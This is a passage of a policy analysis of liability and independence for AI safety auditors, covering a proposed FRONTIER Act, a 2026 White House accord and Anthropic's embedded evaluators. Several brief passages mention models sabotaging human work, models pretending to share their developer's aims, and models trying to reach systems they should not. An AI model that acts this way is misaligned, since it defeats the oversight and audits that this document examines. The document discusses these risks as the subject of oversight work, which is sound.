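To be immune, A would want to show in court that the disaster was foreseeable and that D's model materially contributed to it. These would be strange positions for A to take, because it had approved D's safeguards and victims would need to prove the same points against D.

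#### Compliance auditors, subcontractors and staff

Under the July bill, the unlicensed auditor that checks compliance under section 4(c) gets no immunity. In the June draft, the same licensed body did both jobs and had protection for both. The unlicensed auditor could now face a larger lawsuit than the licensed body, even though its task is simpler and its fee is smaller.

A firm might avoid this by holding a licence. The bill gives "an IVO" immunity from claims about any model it has assessed, and does not expressly require the claim to concern the assessment. If D hired A as both its IVO and its compliance auditor, A could argue that it was immune from claims over careless work in either role. The bill does not expressly forbid one firm from doing both, although later rules on conflicts of interest might.

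It is unclear whether subcontractors would have immunity. If A engaged a group such as METR to examine D's biological tests, that group would "stand in the place of the retaining IVO". A generous reading of those words would give the group A's immunity too. But the rest of the sentence is about obligations, and the immunity clause requires a licence, which the subcontractor would not have. Victims who could not sue A would have a strong reason to sue the subcontractor, and specialists might refuse the work until Congress settled the question.

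The bill also does not mention an IVO's employees. The PREP Act expressly protects the officials, agents and employees of the organisations it covers. Under the FRONTIER Act, A's lead partner signs each report and certifies its accuracy, so a claimant might try to sue the partner personally.

#### Suits by the developer

An IVO has no immunity until a catastrophic risk materialises. If A published a harsh report and D's share price fell, but no such risk materialised, D could sue A under ordinary law. If A told the Secretary of Commerce that D's model posed an imminent danger, and the Secretary suspended the model but further tests found it harmless, D might claim hundreds of millions of dollars in lost revenue. A could defend itself by pointing to its legal duty to report the danger, but it would have to do so at its own expense.

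Under the bill, an independent verification organisation that missed a real danger would face almost no damages, while one that raised a false alarm could face a costly lawsuit. The threat of losing its licence gives it some reason not to miss dangers, but a bill meant to prevent catastrophes should at least treat the two mistakes equally.

After a catastrophe, D would probably lose its own claims against A. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Immunity from liability under the US PREP Act for medical countermeasures* reports that the health department reads the PREP Act as blocking contract claims, and courts could read "all claims for loss" in section 5(q) the same way. The PREP Act does not stop regulators from enforcing the law. Section 5(q) also concerns claims for loss, so prosecutors could presumably still charge an IVO that lied to the government. The section does not block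 claims under foreign law either, so a victim in London might sue A in England.

### The case for protecting auditors

Brundage and colleagues make the main argument for giving auditors some protection from liability. They fear that auditors with little capital will refuse the riskiest clients, because an auditor could owe damages far out of proportion to its fees or its part in the harm.

But the protection they propose differs from section 5(q) in nearly every respect. They want a safe harbour, which protects only people who meet set conditions. It would cover tests and audits done in good faith under disclosed rules, provided the auditors follow established best practices, disclose problems responsibly and do not misuse sensitive information. In a dispute, the auditor would have to show that it had met the conditions, whereas section 5(q) puts the burden of proof on the victim.

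The safe harbour would also protect against threats from developers, which section 5(q) does not address. It would protect researchers whose accounts a developer might suspend for testing its models. Developers could offer much of this protection now, without a law, by publishing permission to test their models and promising not to retaliate. For example, D could promise in its contract not to sue A over an honest report.

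Brundage and colleagues set two limits on protecting auditors: no blanket immunity, and no gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm within the scope of the audit. The FRONTIER Act does not meet the first limit for disasters, because it protects independent verification organisations (IVOs) even when they are careless or reckless. It partly meets the second, because it gives developers no immunity. But a developer could cite its IVO's approval as evidence that it had taken reasonable care, and if a court agreed, victims would have nobody to sue.

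Some proposals would also shield developers that submit to audits. Brundage and colleagues warn against giving companies "something for nothing", such as a broad shield in exchange for a shallow audit by unqualified people. They think the case for such a shield is strongest when a user deliberately misuses a model in a way that even best practices could not plausibly have prevented.

### The case against

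An auditor that might have to pay for a bad opinion has a reason to check more carefully. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that auditors will compete to give developers the least trouble under the Illinois law, because developers choose and pay them. In his view, only "the uncertain prospect" of a later lawsuit would discourage developers from hiring rubber-stamp auditors. He preferred the federal draft because it would let officials write and enforce rules for auditors.

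The FRONTIER Act thus replaces liability with licensing as the way to discipline verifiers. King relies on the threat that the Commerce Department will revoke a careless IVO's licence, and Fathom says that verifiers would be "accountable for real-world outcomes", also through their licences. This works only if officials can recognise poor work and are willing to act on it. Courts do not depend on those officials, so liability could serve as a backup when they fail.

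Lawsuits also reveal how auditors work. It took a trial to show that Arthur Young had not acted on advice from one of its own auditors about Osborne Computer. Section 5(q) would end most cases before anyone examined the auditor's files.

In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, a response to California's plans, Weil and Arnold (2025) called safe harbours that limit ordinary liability "a risky bet" while the size of AI risks is uncertain and robust safeguards are lacking. They were writing about AI in general. Safe harbours for auditors look less risky in one way, since developers would remain liable, but without agreed methods it is harder to know whether an IVO has earned its protection.

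The bill's critics have mostly concentrated on other provisions. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would override state laws immediately, while the market for IVOs would take years to develop. It also says that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations, which would make it even harder for a victim to find an insider. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, described the immunity in the June draft but worried more that licensing would let the industry capture its regulator. Bullock focused on the draft's override of state laws and its failure to make developers act on auditors' advice. According to King, he later called the July version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

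The sponsors have not drawn attention to the immunity. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes how the bill licenses IVOs, lets them subcontract and bans them from misrepresentation, but omits section 5(q).

### Between full liability and immunity

Lawmakers have found several ways to limit what auditors and similar firms owe without excusing them entirely.

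Germany caps the liability of company auditors in section 323 of its Commercial Code. A listed company's auditor owes at most €16 million per audit for ordinary negligence, but there is no cap if the auditor was grossly negligent or acted intentionally. Germany introduced these rules in 2021, after the payments company Wirecard collapsed in a fraud that its auditors had missed for years. The previous cap for listed companies was €4 million, and it applied even to gross negligence.

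A fixed cap makes an auditor much easier to insure. But the German rule governs what an auditor owes the company it audited, so a legislature that copied it for AI would have to extend it to claims by injured members of the public. It would also have to choose the amount carefully, because €16 million is about eight times A's fee but less than 2% of the damage from a disaster of this size.

Under proportionate liability, each wrongdoer pays only for its own share of the fault. Since 1995, American securities law has generally applied a version of this rule to defendants that did not knowingly break the law, with some adjustments if others cannot pay. Several Australian states use proportionate liability for property damage and financial loss but exclude personal injury. That exclusion matters for safety audits because it means that people who were physically hurt do not bear the risk that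 the developer is insolvent.

The EU's rule for credit rating agencies is a closer match to AI auditing, because the agencies also sell opinions to the companies they judge. Since 2013, investors and rated companies have been able to claim damages if an agency broke certain rules intentionally or with gross negligence and the breach affected the rating. Investors must also show that they took due care when they relied on the rating. Under this rule, A would not be liable for an unlucky sample of three releases, but might be liable for deciding to ignore an approval with no test report. D could sue over an unfavourable report only if A had been at least grossly negligent, which would address the concern about developers' lawsuits better than section 5(q) does.

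A 2025 U.S. Senate bill would similarly protect AI developers from some claims over errors that occur when professionals use their products, unless the developer was reckless. The small change from "wilful misconduct" to "recklessness" in section 5(q) would have a large effect.

The FRONTIER Act's own answer is loss of licence, which officials can impose before anyone is hurt and without proving that the IVO caused any damage. How well this deters an IVO depends on how much its licence is worth. If A had six clients and made a profit of $400,000 a year from each, losing the licence would cost it $12 million over five years. That loss could destroy a specialist but would barely affect a Big Four accounting firm, though the firm might care about the bad publicity. Revoking a licence also gives victims no compensation.

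### Who bears the $1 billion

To compare these rules, suppose that more than 50 people are seriously injured, so the immunity applies, and the total loss is $1 billion. The claimants prove negligence and causation, and the court finds the developer 90% at fault and the auditor 10%. The auditor is a large firm that can pay up to $300 million. Under the traditional negligence rule, the victims can claim the full $1 billion from either party, and the two then divide the loss between themselves according to their shares. The cap is $16 million and applies to all claims.

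| Rule (all figures in $ million) | D can pay in full | D can pay only $400 million |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | D 900, A 100, victims 0 | D 400, A 300, victims 300 |
| Proportionate liability | D 900, A 100, victims 0 | D 400, A 100, victims 500 |
| Cap on A's liability | D 984, A 16, victims 0 | D 400, A 16, victims 584 |
| Immunity for A | D 1,000, A 0, victims 0 | D 400, A 0, victims 600 |

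If D can pay, the choice of rule only moves money between D and A. D skipped the test and earned the revenue from the model, so few people would object to D paying A's $100 million. But some American states make each defendant pay only its own share of the damages, and may assign a share to someone who is immune. In such a state, the victims could lose that $100 million even though D is solvent.

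If D cannot pay, immunity doubles the victims' loss from $300 million to $600 million, because A could otherwise pay $300 million. If A were a small research group with $15 million in insurance and savings, the victims would bear $585 million under ordinary negligence and $600 million under immunity. The cap would make no difference, since it is higher than the amount A could pay. Immunity for small auditors therefore reduces victims' compensation only slightly and might persuade more specialists to take the work. Immunity for a large accounting firm deprives victims of substantial compensation and removes a real reason for the firm to be careful.

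Victims would fare worst if D did run the biological-weapons test, but the test was far too easy and A negligently approved it. A court might decide that D owed nothing because it had reasonably trusted a federally licensed expert. Under ordinary negligence, the large firm would pay $300 million and the victims would bear $700 million. Under section 5(q), the victims would bear the whole $1 billion. Congress could prevent this without removing A's immunity, either by making D liable for its IVO's negligence as well as its own or by adding a compensation fund like the one in the PREP Act.

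## The White House accord of September 2026 and the auditors it calls for

While the FRONTIER Act waited in committee, six AI companies accepted a much looser commitment. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The two-page accord is voluntary. It calls for outside auditors, but no government body will license them or check their work.

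### Four layers of control

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

1. The company's own controls monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and attempts by a model to get into systems it should not reach.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
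3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them.

Suppose Developer D signs the accord and has a control meant to block any release that lacks a biological-weapons test report. Auditor A would examine a sample of releases and might find one that went out without a report. But if D had never set up such a control, A could report that all of D's existing controls worked. The third layer is therefore closer to a compliance audit than to an adequacy assessment, although a demanding auditor could argue that a control "works" only if it reduces risk enough.

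The words "auditor or evaluator" also cover two different jobs, so D could satisfy the accord by hiring an accounting firm that never tests a model or an evaluator that never reads the approval file.

### The December deadlines

The accord set no dates. On 3 December, the companies agreed on a timetable with the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the White House published it that evening. According to Stan, by 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditor has no deadline for finishing.

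This order is awkward for the auditor, because D would hire A a month before D's minimum standards are due. In December an accounting firm may have no suitable criteria to use. A could spend January helping D write the standards, but it would then be auditing its own work. A would do better to sign a contract in December that starts the audit only once D has finished the standards without A's help.

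The deadline also leaves developers little time to choose an auditor carefully. There are 19 working days from 4 December to the end of the month, excluding Christmas Day, and the EU code suggests keeping a public call for evaluators open for 20 working days. A developer that started looking in December would probably have to take whoever was free. But the companies have known since September that they would need an auditor, and some already work with evaluators.

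### What the audit firms object to

Desai, whose firm Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, calls the accord encouraging but points out that it does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. D might hire a large accounting firm and a team of biologists for six months, while a competitor might pay a consultant to interview three managers. Illinois at least requires "demonstrated competence", though the term is vague.

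Desai also worries that if an evaluator agrees to examine only a few safeguards and reports favourably on them, customers may take the report as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants assessors to have minimum qualifications, disclose their commercial relationships before they start, explain their methods, and submit to independent quality review. Their reports should state what they left out. Accreditation would help "where appropriate", and the cost should not shut out smaller developers.

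Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, makes a more commercial argument in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). Sullivan argues that a credible market protects both the public and careful auditors, whose competitors might otherwise undercut them. If a thorough audit costs $2 million and a superficial one costs $100,000, and both satisfy the accord, a developer that only wants to keep its promise will buy the cheaper one.

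Both firms would gain from rules that favoured established auditors. Requiring accreditation under the existing ISO standards, for example, would suit Schellman and might exclude METR, which knows far more about frontier models. But both firms are right that the definitions are missing.

The administration has shown little interest in filling the gap itself. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Mascellino, Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

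The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and accepted that the measures might eventually become law. Those meetings could produce qualifications for auditors. The companies know best what access is practical, but they would be setting the rules for their own auditors.

### Outside reviews before the accord

Some signatories had already let outsiders examine their safety work, and METR did much of that examination. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models sabotaging human work was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, and METR then obtained further private evidence in writing and in conversation.

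In March, METR (2026) did a similar review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, again with the unredacted text. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the danger of models automating AI research. METR later updated this review and expected Anthropic to change the public version of its report to reflect the update. This suggests that the reviews had some influence.

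In these reviews, METR tested a company's reasoning about risk but did not search its files. If D had written a risk report that left out the untested model, a reviewer could have judged every argument in it correctly without learning of the omission.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part and gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Four of the six companies in the accord therefore have some experience of this kind of examination. Nvidia and SpaceX did not take part.

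OpenAI and Anthropic have the longest record. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on model evaluations since March 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the model's developer, either OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three, on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, involved no cooperation from the companies.

METR's main credential is its published record. A reader can look up what METR found and how, which is more informative than many professional certificates, but judging whether the work was good takes expertise.

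### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Anthropic went further in September, shortly before the accord, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed it to giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Their job would include verifying that the company keeps its safety commitments and reporting incidents, so it overlaps with a governance audit. They could watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to staff. An evaluator with that access at D might have heard about the missing test in time for D to run it before the release.

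#### Accenture

The first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work.

That is $200 million a year from each company. At METR's top salary, one company's share would pay for about 400 people, more than 11 times METR's staff. Much of the money may go to training and computing instead, but it is far more than anyone has spent on frontier audits so far. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that there was no settled way to fund them.

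Accenture's independence is questionable. It helps businesses and governments adopt AI, and in December 2025 it agreed to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude and sell services based on it. A harsh report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. Accenture could have this conflict and still meet the usual limits on fees from one client, because even Anthropic's whole $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue of roughly $70 billion.

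#### METR

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. The update's requirements for evaluators include expertise, such as an understanding of how tests can mislead, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. They also include independence, which means owning no shares in Anthropic and not depending on it financially or operationally.

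These are sensible criteria, though Anthropic wrote them and decides who meets them. They also suit evaluators better than auditors. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would let a second team check the first team's results, which is how researchers caught false pollution readings in Gujarat.

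The most detailed criticism came from a newsletter. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR lacks independence, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. The article quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw.

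Anthropic's criteria do not obviously cover friendships, which are neither shareholdings nor sources of income. METR's openness about the ties helps readers allow for them but does not remove them. The point about authority seems stronger still. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. A developer that dismissed an embedded evaluator would mainly risk bad publicity, whereas the Illinois law would require a developer that dismissed its auditor to hire another.

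#### What the evaluators can publish

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the METR team can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. The first major report after the announcement was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Its stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

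METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions were made and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of what is missing. This requires a lot of trust because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it.

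In the pilot earlier in the year, by contrast, METR reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted in the text. The two projects had different subjects, so the comparison is weak. Still, deeper access probably leads to more redaction, because it brings evaluators closer to the secrets competitors want most.

This should be less of a problem for a compliance audit. A finding such as "D released one model without the promised test" would not help a competitor build anything, so D would struggle to justify removing it on commercial grounds.

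### Who could serve as the accord's auditor

Anthropic mentioned the accord's promise of outside auditors or evaluators just before announcing METR's access, so it may count its existing evaluators towards that promise. None of the three is an obvious governance auditor.

| Evaluator | Profession | Strength | Weakness as an auditor under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit research group | Long record of evaluating frontier models and reviewing risk reports | Few staff, and social ties to developers |
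| SecureBio | Specialist in biological risk | Could tell a serious biological-weapons test from a token one | Covers only part of the risk |
| Accenture | Consulting firm | Large staff, and experience of how businesses use AI | Sells services based on Claude |

METR is a good fit for the accord's word "evaluator" but a weaker fit for the December commitment to "hire" an "auditor", because it accepts no payment and has mostly evaluated models and reviewed arguments. Nobody will enforce the wording, but the difference matters to anyone who reads "externally audited" on a developer's website. A mixed team led by an accounting firm could cover more of the work than METR.

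Because the accord creates no legal requirements, ordinary negligence law would decide what an auditor owed for a careless report. A's main reader would be D's board committee, so an outside investor would struggle to show that A meant the report to guide investors. If D's staff had hidden the missing test, D's own claim would be stronger than usual, because the accord makes the board committee responsible for acting on the auditor's findings. An injured member of the public could cite the accord as evidence that the audit was meant to protect the public, though a voluntary promise is weaker evidence than a statute.

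An unpaid auditor would not necessarily be safer, because under *Hedley Byrne* a duty of care can arise without a fee.
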